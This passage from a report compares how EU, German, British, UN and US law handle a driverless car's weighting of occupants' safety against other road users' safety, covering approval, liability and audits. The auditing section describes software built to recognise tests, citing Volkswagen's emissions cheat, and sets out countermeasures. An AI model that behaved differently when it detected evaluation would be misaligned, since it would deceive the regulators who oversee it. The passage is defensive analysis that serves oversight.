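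The comparison between occupants and people outside the car appears at a lower level of law, in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance on approval and operation. If the car can avert a danger to its occupants' lives only by endangering someone else's life, it must not treat the protection of others as "nachrangig", or subordinate. Von Ungern-Sternberg's case of the lorry in the wrong lane fits this rule exactly, because the car could save its occupant only by swerving into a passer-by.

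The barrier example does not fit, because the pedestrian is already in danger and swerving would endanger the occupant. The ordinance requires a car to avoid collisions if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers nobody, occupants included. A 2% risk of death surely counts as endangering someone, so this duty, read literally, does not require the swerve, whereas the equality reading of the EU rule does. The ordinance also requires a general weighing of risks to everyone affected, so an authority could still object to a car that braked without swerving. But the specific duties come close to Lütge's view that the car should brake and not sacrifice its driver.

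German rules may address aggregate risk better than EU rules. Before driverless cars can operate in an area, a local authority must find that they will not significantly endanger people's life and limb beyond the usual risk from local traffic. If "people" means each group of people rather than everyone combined, the taxis in the example might fail this test, because pedestrians would be in more danger than before. The ordinance does not specify which meaning applies.

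### Britain's unfinished principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not mention the choice between protecting occupants and protecting other road users. It leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles, which the government must prepare and put before Parliament. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles.

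The government called for evidence on the principles in summer 2025 and planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The statement could include a non-subordination rule, but the Act does not require one.

The aim of safer roads has the same weakness as the EU definition, because a fall in total deaths could satisfy it. The comparison with a careful and competent driver is more promising. Such a driver does not squeeze past a cyclist to keep a passenger further from a lorry, and a regulator could object to a car that did so even if its total casualties were low. That objection would be harder to make if the final principles apply the standard only to a car's overall record and not to how it drives.

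### The UN regulation and China

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. A manufacturer must present a safety case, a documented argument that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

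A companion text, the global technical regulation, is meant for countries whether or not they use type approval. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the regulation's main requirements as a safety management system, testing in simulation and on tracks and roads, a safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in use. None of these ranks occupants against other people. A manufacturer could use the safety case to explain how a car divides risk between the two groups, but could also meet these main requirements with a single risk figure for everyone.

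This may matter in Europe too. The 2026 amendment was partly meant to align EU definitions with the UN's. If the EU ever relied on UN approval alone, the non-subordination rule would lapse unless someone carried it over.

China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued China's separate 2025 ethics guidance for research and development on driving automation. The guidance advises developers and is not a condition of approval. It makes a general commitment to human life and safety, which does not by itself settle whose life a car should protect when an occupant and a pedestrian are both at risk.

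### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so there is no approval stage at which an official would ask how much priority a vehicle gives its occupants over other people. The standards deal mostly with equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, belts and airbags. None specifies how an automated driving system should choose between people.

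The Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016 noted that a car might be able to protect one person only at another's expense. It asked companies to openly develop methods for resolving such conflicts, with input from passengers, vulnerable road users and others. The guidance was voluntary, and its replacement a year later dropped the topic.

The UN text does not change this automatically. Each country has to implement the global technical regulation through its own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The American representative said in January that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment.

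State rules mostly cover permits, insurance and traffic law. California requires a company to certify that its cars can obey the vehicle code and that it considers them safe for public roads. The state's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, also requires a passenger safety plan. The plan covers matters such as safe pick-ups and harassment by fellow riders, but not whom the car should hit if it can't avoid a crash.

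An American robotaxi company could therefore choose a weight of 20 without breaking any of these rules, as long as its cars obeyed traffic law. Federal regulators could still seek a recall if they noticed the resulting behaviour and concluded that it was an unreasonable risk to safety.

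## Liability for harm to occupants and to others

A robotaxi company may have to pay for injuries that result from favouring its passengers, even where approval rules allow it to do so. If an injured passenger costs the company more than an injured pedestrian, it has a financial reason to protect passengers first, regardless of what its engineers think is fair. The incentive depends on who can sue, what they have to prove and how much they win.

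### Negligence and design defects

In the United States, injured passengers and pedestrians can both bring two main kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, they argue that the company did not take reasonable care. In a design defect claim, they argue that the design made the car unreasonably dangerous.

Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent. In the lorry example from the section on ordinary driving, a car with an occupant weight of 20 passes the cyclist at 1 metre. Leaving 2 metres would save 1.6 cyclists per billion passes but kill 0.3 more occupants. The added danger to occupants is part of the precaution's burden, but a court would have no reason to count it twenty times over. On these figures the company is negligent, and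 the formula works like an occupant weight of 1.

Under the risk-utility test, one of two that American courts use for design defects, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. If a car's planning software gives an explicit weight to occupants' safety relative to other people's, a claimant can propose a different weight as the alternative, which makes the case unusually simple. The test also protects a company from its passengers' claims if its cars weigh everyone's safety equally. For example, if a car swerved into a roadside barrier at a 2% risk of death to its rider, to avoid a 30% risk to a pedestrian, an injured rider would have to argue for a design that left the pedestrian with the larger risk.

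Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test gives less guidance here because reasonable expectations may conflict. A rider may expect a taxi not to steer into a barrier, while a pedestrian may expect it not to run her over for the rider's sake. California's courts reserve the test for cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be, so the courts would probably apply the risk-utility test to a dispute about a planner's trade-offs. The state's supreme court held in 1969 that bystanders deserve more protection from defective products than buyers do, because buyers can inspect a product before buying it.

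A cyclist who can show that the design was bad still has to show that it caused her injury. In the lorry example, cars that leave 1 metre have 20 collisions with cyclists per billion passes, and cars that leave 2 metres have 4. If the wider gap prevents the other 16, there is an 80% chance that a cyclist hit by the first kind of car would have been unhurt with the second. That meets the usual American standard of "more likely than not". But a car with a weight of 5 leaves 1.5 metres and has 8 collisions, so the chance is exactly 50% and the cyclist loses. Half the cyclists hit by such cars are injured because the company favoured the car's occupants, but none of them can prove it. A company is therefore much safer legally if its cars favour their occupants moderately rather than extremely.

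Companies will also compare their cars with human drivers. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This would be a good defence against a claim that the car reacted too slowly, but a weaker one against a claim that a careful driver would already have been going slower past a school at drop-off time.

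### Paying without proof of fault

In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle, roughly whoever runs it at their own expense, must compensate pedestrians and others injured by its operation even if nobody was at fault. Diestel, in *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, concludes that this rule still works when nobody is driving, because a moving vehicle is dangerous even if its software never makes a mistake. A keeper cannot avoid liability by claiming that a software error was force majeure, although an unavoidable hacking attack might qualify. The separate liability of drivers no longer applies because there is no driver. Whoever orders the trip must check the car for obvious defects and not interfere with it, but does not have to supervise the driving.

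Under German law, the keeper of a robotaxi will usually be the company that operates it, and that company owes riders and pedestrians compensation on nearly the same terms. With a private car, a person outside has an easier claim than a keeper injured inside. A pedestrian hit by the car can claim from the keeper's insurer, but the keeper can't claim against herself, so she has to show that the manufacturer sold a defective product.

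For claims against manufacturers, Diestel proposes a minimum standard of safety. Under it, accidents involving a maker's autonomous fleet should cost, on average, half as much as accidents involving human drivers. This is stricter than the EU's approval test, and the hypothetical taxis in the previous section, which cut total deaths by a quarter, would probably fail it. But as with the EU test, a fleet could meet the standard while pedestrian deaths rose, if occupant deaths fell enough. Diestel separates this minimum from the safety required of a particular car in a particular accident, so a pedestrian could still argue that the car had handled her accident badly.

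In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate anyone injured, inside or outside the vehicle, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person's own carelessness reduces the payment. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was responsible. Injured passengers and pedestrians don't have to find out how the vehicle's planner works, but the insurer may have to in order to recover the money.

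### What passengers gain and sign away

Several American states hold common carriers, businesses that offer transport to the public, to a higher standard of care than ordinary drivers. California's civil code requires anyone who carries people for reward to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety. Other states do not, including New York, whose highest court dropped the stricter standard in 1998 and now requires only reasonable care of carriers.

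California's definition of a common carrier covers everyone who offers to carry the public, which describes a robotaxi service well. In 2016 a federal judge let two passengers pursue their claim that Uber was a common carrier, although Uber has argued that it is a technology company that connects riders with independent drivers. That argument would be even harder to make for a company whose own software does the driving.

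A carrier's duty of utmost care makes a passenger's claim more likely to succeed, because a questionable manoeuvre could meet the duty of reasonable care owed to a pedestrian but fall short of the utmost care owed to a passenger. The company can therefore expect to pay more often for injuries inside the car, but its duty to passengers does not entitle it to endanger anyone else.

A contract can have the opposite effect. Ride-hailing terms commonly send disputes to private arbitration, where there is no jury. In 2024, a New Jersey appeals court held that a couple badly hurt in an Uber crash had to arbitrate because someone using the wife's phone had accepted Uber's terms. The couple said their daughter had done so while ordering food. A similar clause in a robotaxi company's terms can keep its customers out of court, but not a pedestrian who never agreed to it. It is less clear whether the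 clause binds a customer's guest or child.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person" is entitled to expect. That person does not have to be a buyer or a user, so pedestrians can claim on the same basis as passengers.

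The most important changes concern evidence. Delventhal (2025), in *Die Zukunft am Steuer*, treats the difficulty of proving what happened inside a self-learning system as one of the main problems of liability for autonomous cars. Under the directive, a pedestrian's claim against a manufacturer could go like this:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as video of the car staying on course when it had room to swerve.
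2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrets get protection but are not exempt.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the car was defective.
4. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
5. If the car was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

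The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions. But the fourth step lets an injured pedestrian use the EU's non-subordination rule, otherwise only a condition of approval, to support a claim. If the disclosed files contained a weight of 20 for emergencies, the pedestrian could argue that the car was programmed to rank life outside it below life inside. If that argument succeeded, the manufacturer would have to prove that the car was not defective. The argument would fail under the narrow reading in the previous section, by which the rule bans only absolute priority.

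The directive also helps people who cannot understand a complex system even after disclosure. If proof is excessively difficult, they need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI works. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so it is not yet clear whether this would help the cyclist whose injury had a 50% chance of resulting from the car's settings.

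Disclosure is less useful when the planner is learned, because it may have no explicit weighting of occupants against other road users to disclose. A court can make a company compile or classify evidence it already has, and an internal comparison of how the car treats occupants and cyclists would be very valuable. That power probably doesn't extend to ordering new simulations.

Manufacturers are not liable for a defect that resulted from complying with the law. If the non-subordination rule requires equal weights, this defence could protect a manufacturer from a claim by an occupant who was hurt because the car did not favour her. If the rule only bans absolute priority, the manufacturer chose equal weights freely, so the defence does not apply, although a court might well find no defect. Manufacturers can also avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but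 this defence does not help a company that set the weight deliberately.

Neither a contract nor national law can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Another person's contribution to the accident does not reduce that liability, though the injured person's own fault may.

Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German parliament adopted the country's version of the directive in October 2026, and expects that courts will have to work out when software errors justify a claim. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), follows the directive closely and keeps the old law for products that reach the market by 8 December. It also explains how the new claims fit with the keeper's liability. After a crash, the keeper's insurer can pay the victims as before and then seek the money from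 the manufacturer, and from the provider of a connected service if that service was at fault.

Courts normally judge a product by the standards of the day it went on sale, but under the bill the relevant date moves forward if the manufacturer keeps control of the product through its ability to send software updates. A car whose weighting of occupants against other road users seemed acceptable in 2027 might therefore be defective in 2032. The bill also removes the €85 million limit on what a manufacturer owes for personal injuries caused by the same defect. Claims over a defective setting copied into every car in a fleet could have reached that limit.

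The government expects few disclosure orders. It estimates that they will cost German companies a total of about €26,000 a year, which would barely cover one thorough examination of a car's planning software.

### The Benavides verdict

The best-known recent damages award to people outside a car involved a driver-assistance system rather than a driverless car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which required his supervision, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

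In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

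Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs in its support in July. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, reports that a coalition led by the Chamber objects to making companies liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cut would still leave Tesla owing roughly $170 million, made up of $42.6 million in compensation and about $128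 million in punitive damages.

The award shows how much an injury outside the car can cost a company, although the jury did not have to decide whether Tesla favoured its drivers over other people. The $42.6 million was only Tesla's 33% share of the compensation. In a driverless car, with no driver to bear the other 67%, the same losses would have cost Tesla about $129 million before punitive damages. Under the European directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims full compensation even if a careless driver was also at fault, and would have to recover the driver's share from him.

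### The weight that costs a company least

A company that cared only about money would choose the occupant weight that minimised its expected costs. Let C(in) be what a death inside the car costs it on average and C(out) what a death outside costs it. For each possible path, its expected cost is

C(in) × (expected deaths inside) + C(out) × (expected deaths outside)

Dividing by C(out) does not change which path is cheapest, and it turns this into the planner's formula from the first section, with

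w = C(in) / C(out)

Suppose every successful claim against an American robotaxi company is worth $10 million. Suppose also that claims for dead riders succeed 90% of the time, because the company is a common carrier, and claims for people killed outside the vehicle succeed 60% of the time. The average costs per claim are then $9 million and $6 million, so w is 1.5. The table shows how w changes if the company also loses $9 million in bookings after a rider's death, or if the legal rules change. The last column gives the resulting gap in the lorry example. All the figures are invented.

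| What the company pays for | Death inside ($m) | Death outside ($m) | w | Gap to cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 m |
| Damages, with riders' awards halved by arbitration | 4.5 | 6 | 0.75 | 2 m |
| Damages and lost bookings | 18 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 m |
| Damages capped at $5 million per person, and lost bookings | 13.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 m |
| Damages, lost bookings, and $100 million in punitive damages after one in ten successful outside claims | 18 | 12 | 1.5 | 2 m |
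| Lost bookings only | 9 | 0 | unlimited | 1 m |

The damages cap raises the weight from 3 to 4.5, even though it treats everyone alike. It reduces what the company pays for deaths on both sides but not its loss of customers, so the customers' preferences count for more. A cap on the total for each accident can also distort the choice. German keepers of driverless cars owe at most €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, unless they were at fault. If each victim's claim were worth €1 million, hitting 20 pedestrians would cost a faultless keeper no more than hitting ten.

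In the last row, the company's insurer pays all damages for a fixed premium. The company saves no money by protecting pedestrians, so only the loss of bookings influences its choice, and it gives occupants priority. If the insurer instead raises the premium in line with expected claims, the company again pays for the harm its settings cause. A large operator probably pays much of this cost either way, because an insurer will notice how many claims thousands of identical cars produce. California does not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so those remain a deterrent.

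Deaths outside the vehicle, and not only riders' deaths, may lose a company business. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits after regulators accused it of withholding part of what had happened, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. If a death outside the vehicle also costs a company $9 million in lost business, the weight in the third row falls from 3 to 1.2.

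Damages are also a poor guide to how bad an injury is. The Benavides jury awarded more to the survivor than to the dead woman's estate, and lifelong care can make a severe injury much more expensive than a death. The difference is larger in Germany. If someone dies instantly and leaves no dependants, the family may receive little more than funeral costs and a payment for grief of around €10,000 per close relative. A planner that minimised payouts would therefore sometimes kill a person rather than paralyse one. It would also give high earners more weight, since damages include lost income. For these reasons, a company should not base its software's weights on its legal costs, even if those weights averaged 1.

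A company that sells private cars faces a different calculation, because buyers may pay more for a car that favours them, or less, as the surveys suggest in some countries. In Germany, the keeper's insurer compensates the pedestrian first, and the manufacturer bears the cost only if the insurer can prove a defect. When insurers rarely try to recover their money, the manufacturer has little financial reason to protect people outside its cars.

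### Programming the preference on purpose

Deliberate occupant priority would probably count as a design defect in many of the cases discussed so far, because a safer alternative is easily available. This is less clear when the car must choose between one occupant's life and one other person's, since neither choice reduces the total harm. Giving harm to occupants a weight of 1.5 would rarely change what a car does, so few victims could show that the weighting had made a difference.

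Punitive damages usually require more than proof of a defect. In many states, the victim must show that the company acted maliciously or consciously disregarded other people's safety. A company document with the instruction "save our customer whatever happens outside" would be powerful evidence of that. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture when the car was hit from behind. The jury had seen evidence that Ford knew about the danger and had decided against inexpensive fixes. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million, but the case still shows the legal risk a company takes when it records how much it values a life.

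That warning could encourage companies to avoid stating how much their cars favour occupants. A jury could object to an explicit weight of 2 in one planner, but may find no number to object to in a learned planner that behaves as though its weight were 10. Punishing a company for calculating its weight would therefore give an advantage to companies that avoided the calculation. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a reasonable, documented weight as evidence of care, and by asking a company without one how it checked that its cars were not favouring their occupants.

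Criminal charges are less likely than civil claims. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three young women died in a Pinto, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980. German criminal law applies only to individuals, and it may be hard to find one person whose decision caused a particular death, though authorities can fine a company. Knowing that every model it sells will be involved in some deaths does not by itself make a carmaker criminally liable. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if a company had knowingly made its cars more dangerous to pedestrians so that it could advertise them as safer for buyers.

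The law is lenient towards people who act on reflex. In 1941, a New York court held that a taxi driver was not negligent when he jumped out of his moving cab to escape an armed robber, and the cab rolled on and hit a mother and her two children. The court reasoned that someone in a sudden emergency has no time to weigh the options. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a company that programmed its taxis to protect their occupants at the expense of pedestrians, because the company would have had months to consider the choice.

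The defence of necessity also fits poorly. As Contissa and colleagues argued about their ethical knob, a programmer is not in danger when she makes the choice. Germany's criminal code excuses people who commit an unlawful act to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them from an immediate threat to life, which does not cover a programmer protecting a customer. The code's other form of necessity can justify protecting a stranger, but only if the interest saved substantially outweighs the one sacrificed, and German law does not rank one life above another.

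Many American states allow a broader "choice of evils" defence, which requires the harm avoided to be greater than the harm done. The person making the choice need not be in danger, so a programmer could at least try to use it. The defence might apply if a car killed its one occupant to save five pedestrians, but it would not apply in the reverse case.

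## How outsiders could check a car's priorities

Approval authorities and courts can act on a car's priorities only if they can find out what those priorities are. A company could publish an occupant weight, but somebody would still have to check that its cars follow it. An outsider could read the company's documents and code, test its software in a simulator, study records of particular crashes, or compare injuries across a fleet.

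### Reading the documents and code

In the EU, an approval authority already has the right to look. Under Annex III of the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the assessment goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer submits documents that explain the software's functions and outline its architecture. They list every input and describe how it affects the car's behaviour.
2. The manufacturer analyses possible hazards, including how the car decides on emergency manoeuvres. It may keep this confidential material on its own premises, but the authority can inspect it there.
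3. The authority makes spot checks to see whether the safety argument is logical and whether the software implements it.
4. The authority runs or witnesses tests on a track and on the road, and chooses details such as the car's speed and the target's position.

If the car's inputs include seat sensors, for example, an inspector can check whether it drives differently with someone aboard. An explicit weighting for occupants' safety would be even easier to spot.

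The compulsory tests are less useful. They check that the car avoids hazards such as a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h or a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, but they don't include situations where protecting the dummy would endanger the passengers. The closest thing to a trade-off is in the braking criteria for shuttles with standing or unbelted passengers, which assume braking of up to 6 m/s² for a pedestrian or cyclist, but only 2.4 m/s² for a vehicle that cuts in. Under the regulation, passengers therefore have to accept a greater risk of falling to protect a pedestrian than to protect a driver.

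The authority may test any requirement in Annex II, so it could add a test of the non-subordination rule, but it would have to design the test without official guidance. The 2024 guide by Ciuffo and colleagues does not cover the rule. The Joint Research Centre has issued two addenda to the guide. The first covers safety management and remote management. The second, also by Ciuffo and colleagues, covers testing and operating conditions but gives no guidance on the rule or anything else in Annex II.

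The assessors' training may not help either. They must know one standard on malfunctions and another on systems that work as designed but not well enough, but a car that favours its occupants on purpose has neither problem.

An inspector who finds an explicit weight in the code also needs to check the injury model. Suppose the code gives occupants and pedestrians equal weight, but the injury model estimates the risk to pedestrians at half its true level. The car will then behave as if occupants counted twice as much. A learned planner may have no explicit weight, only the rewards used in training, which are an unreliable guide to the car's priorities.

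### Finding the point where the car switches

An auditor can also measure the weight from outside, using simulated scenes that are identical except for one person's risk. The EU's minimum tests do not include this, but the procedure is fairly simple:

1. Choose a scene in which protecting the occupant endangers someone outside, such as the barrier example.
2. Estimate each person's risk under each option, using injury data that the company did not supply.
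3. Keep the occupant's risk fixed and raise the pedestrian's in steps, for example by placing her closer to the car so that it has less room to brake.
4. Run each version many times with slightly different sensor noise, and count how often the car swerves.
5. Find the level of risk at which it swerves half the time.

The table shows invented results for a car whose occupant has a 2% risk of death if it swerves. The pedestrian's risks come from Monfort and Mueller's curve.

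| Impact speed if the car brakes straight | Pedestrian's risk of death | Swerves in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 2% | 3 |
| 42 km/h | 4% | 21 |
| 46 km/h | 6% | 50 |
| 50 km/h | 10% | 84 |
| 56 km/h | 19% | 98 |

The implied weight is the threshold from the first section, calculated at the switching point. There, swerving lowers the pedestrian's risk by 6 percentage points and raises the occupant's by 2, so the weight is 6 divided by 2, or 3.

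Both risks are estimates. If their errors are independent, the relative error in the weight w is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the occupant's risk is uncertain by 30%, and the impact speed by 2 km/h, which changes the pedestrian's risk by about 25%. The combined error is then about 39%, so if the estimated weight is 3, the true weight could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 4.2. The test can distinguish a weight of 3 from a weight of 20, but not from a weight of 2.

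Krügel and Uhl's comparison of occupied and empty cars avoids injury estimates because every collision in it is equally harmful. An auditor could put a planner through the same scenes, comparing an occupied car with an empty one driving between vehicles that each carry one more person. If the planner keeps the occupied car closer to the middle, it is favouring the occupant. This test works only if the planner takes into account how many people are in other vehicles, which many planners may not do.

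The implied weight also reflects any errors in the car's injury model. The harm to the pedestrian is the same if an error caused it, but the company would have to fix the injury model rather than the weight.

Some cars will not have a switching point. A car that always brakes in its lane never swerves into the barrier, which suggests that it gives its occupant unlimited weight. But the same car would also stay in its lane if a lorry were heading for it and swerving would put a passer-by at slight risk. Its occupant would die, which suggests a weight close to zero. An auditor who tested only one of these scenarios would draw the wrong conclusion.

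The method also works for routine driving. In the lorry example, a car with a weight of 3 passes the cyclist at 1.5 metres. The auditor can then move the lorry further away to reduce the risk of hitting it. Once that risk has fallen by a third at every gap, 1.5 and 2 metres score equally for this car, and any further fall makes it pass at 2 metres. A car with a weight of 5 would not switch to 2 metres until the risk had fallen by 60%.

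A company could cheat by writing software that recognises the test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, which reduced their emissions when they detected laboratory conditions. An auditor can make cheating harder by keeping the test scenes secret, hiding them among hours of ordinary driving, and testing software copied from a car already on the road.

Making simulations realistic is harder. Simulated pedestrians may not hesitate or jump back as real ones do, and a learned planner may react oddly to artificial images. EU rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations match physical tests, and to complete a minimum set of track and road tests even if they use simulation. An auditor could similarly repeat a few of the paired scenes on a track, with a soft dummy in the road and sandbags belted into the seats.

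### What a crash log leaves out

Annex II of the EU regulation lists 17 kinds of event that an automated driving system must record. They include:

- the start and end of emergency operation
- a detected collision
- a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a safe stop
- a failure of the vehicle or its driving system
- requests to and from a remote operator
- lane changes and deliberate lane crossings shortly before an emergency or collision.

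For each event, the log must contain the date, time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The recorded times may be off by a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. The European Commission left the list of required contents unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

The list does not include the paths the car considered and rejected. Suppose two cars, with weights of 1 and 20, each hit a pedestrian at 32 km/h after braking in a straight line. Their logs could be identical, even though at 61 km/h the first car would have swerved and the second would still have braked straight.

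If investigators can reconstruct the risks, a crash puts a limit on the weight. A car that hits a pedestrian at 61 km/h when it could have swerved into the barrier has an implied weight of at least 15. At 32 km/h the lower limit is 0.5, which rules out very little.

A car's priorities would be much easier to check if it logged the options it rejected. If it stored its ten best paths ten times a second, the last 30 seconds before a crash would contain 3,000 paths, or only 3 megabytes at a kilobyte each. The scores a learned planner gives these paths may not show how much each person's risk counted, but investigators could rerun the crash in a simulator with the same software version, then change who is in the car and see whether the car acts differently.

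Logs are also of little use if the company decides who sees them. The Cruise crash of October 2023 illustrates this problem, although it had nothing to do with favouring occupants. After first stopping, the robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that this probably injured her further.

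Cruise's first report to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. California's regulators said the company had shown them video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown them everything. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

A European-style log would have recorded a collision followed by a minimal risk manoeuvre. This would have given regulators a reason to ask why the car had moved again, though it would not have shown that a woman was under the car. EU rules require the data to be protected against tampering and readable through a standard connection, so an authority with a legal right to the log does not have to rely on the company's summary.

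American regulators depend heavily on crash accounts that the companies write themselves. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted at least part of nearly all these accounts, and all of some. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the accounts with the coded fields in the same reports. In at least 18% of reports that recorded an airbag deployment, and 7.5% of those that recorded an injury, the written account never mentioned it.

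Jang used a language model to read the accounts, and its output tended to follow the companies' framing. The points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent investigator, is examining the Waymo crash that injured a child in Santa Monica and can demand the company's data. Its investigation may provide an outside check on Waymo's claim that a human driver would have hit the child at a much higher speed.

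### Injuries across a fleet

Waymo publishes more about its safety record than its competitors do. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. The table compares its injury crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals were calculated for this report from Waymo's counts, on the assumption that the human figures are exact.

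| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |

The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive. Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police and raises the human figures to account for them. Without that correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 63 pedestrian injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 89%.

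An earlier, peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found similar results over 56.7 million miles. It reported 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, with an interval of 87% to 99%. It also found statistically significant reductions for pedestrians and cyclists, which Waymo gives as 92% and 82%.

Independent evidence is more limited. Teoh and colleagues, who work at IIHS, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, but only one of its crashes involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists. The pedestrian crash rate was 0.24 times the human rate, with an interval of 0.03 to 1.69. The cyclist crash rate was 1.19 times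 the human rate, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers.

Only Waymo releases its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say Waymo's record covers only urban roads that the company has already mapped.

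None of these figures separates Waymo's passengers from other people, which is their biggest gap for judging whether the cars favour either group. The federal reports give the worst injury in each crash, but not how many people were hurt or which vehicle they were in.

Airbag data can mislead, although they seem to offer a way round this problem. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself were 95% rarer than for human drivers. Crashes that set off airbags only in other vehicles were about 56% rarer, a figure found by subtracting the first group from all crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. The difference might look like favouritism towards Waymo's passengers.

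A more likely explanation is that other drivers often run into the back of Waymo's cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. The striking car's front airbags are more likely to go off than those of the car it hits.

Empty cars also distort the comparison. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had nobody inside. In one set of 167 driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had someone aboard, 44% of crashes caused an injury, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

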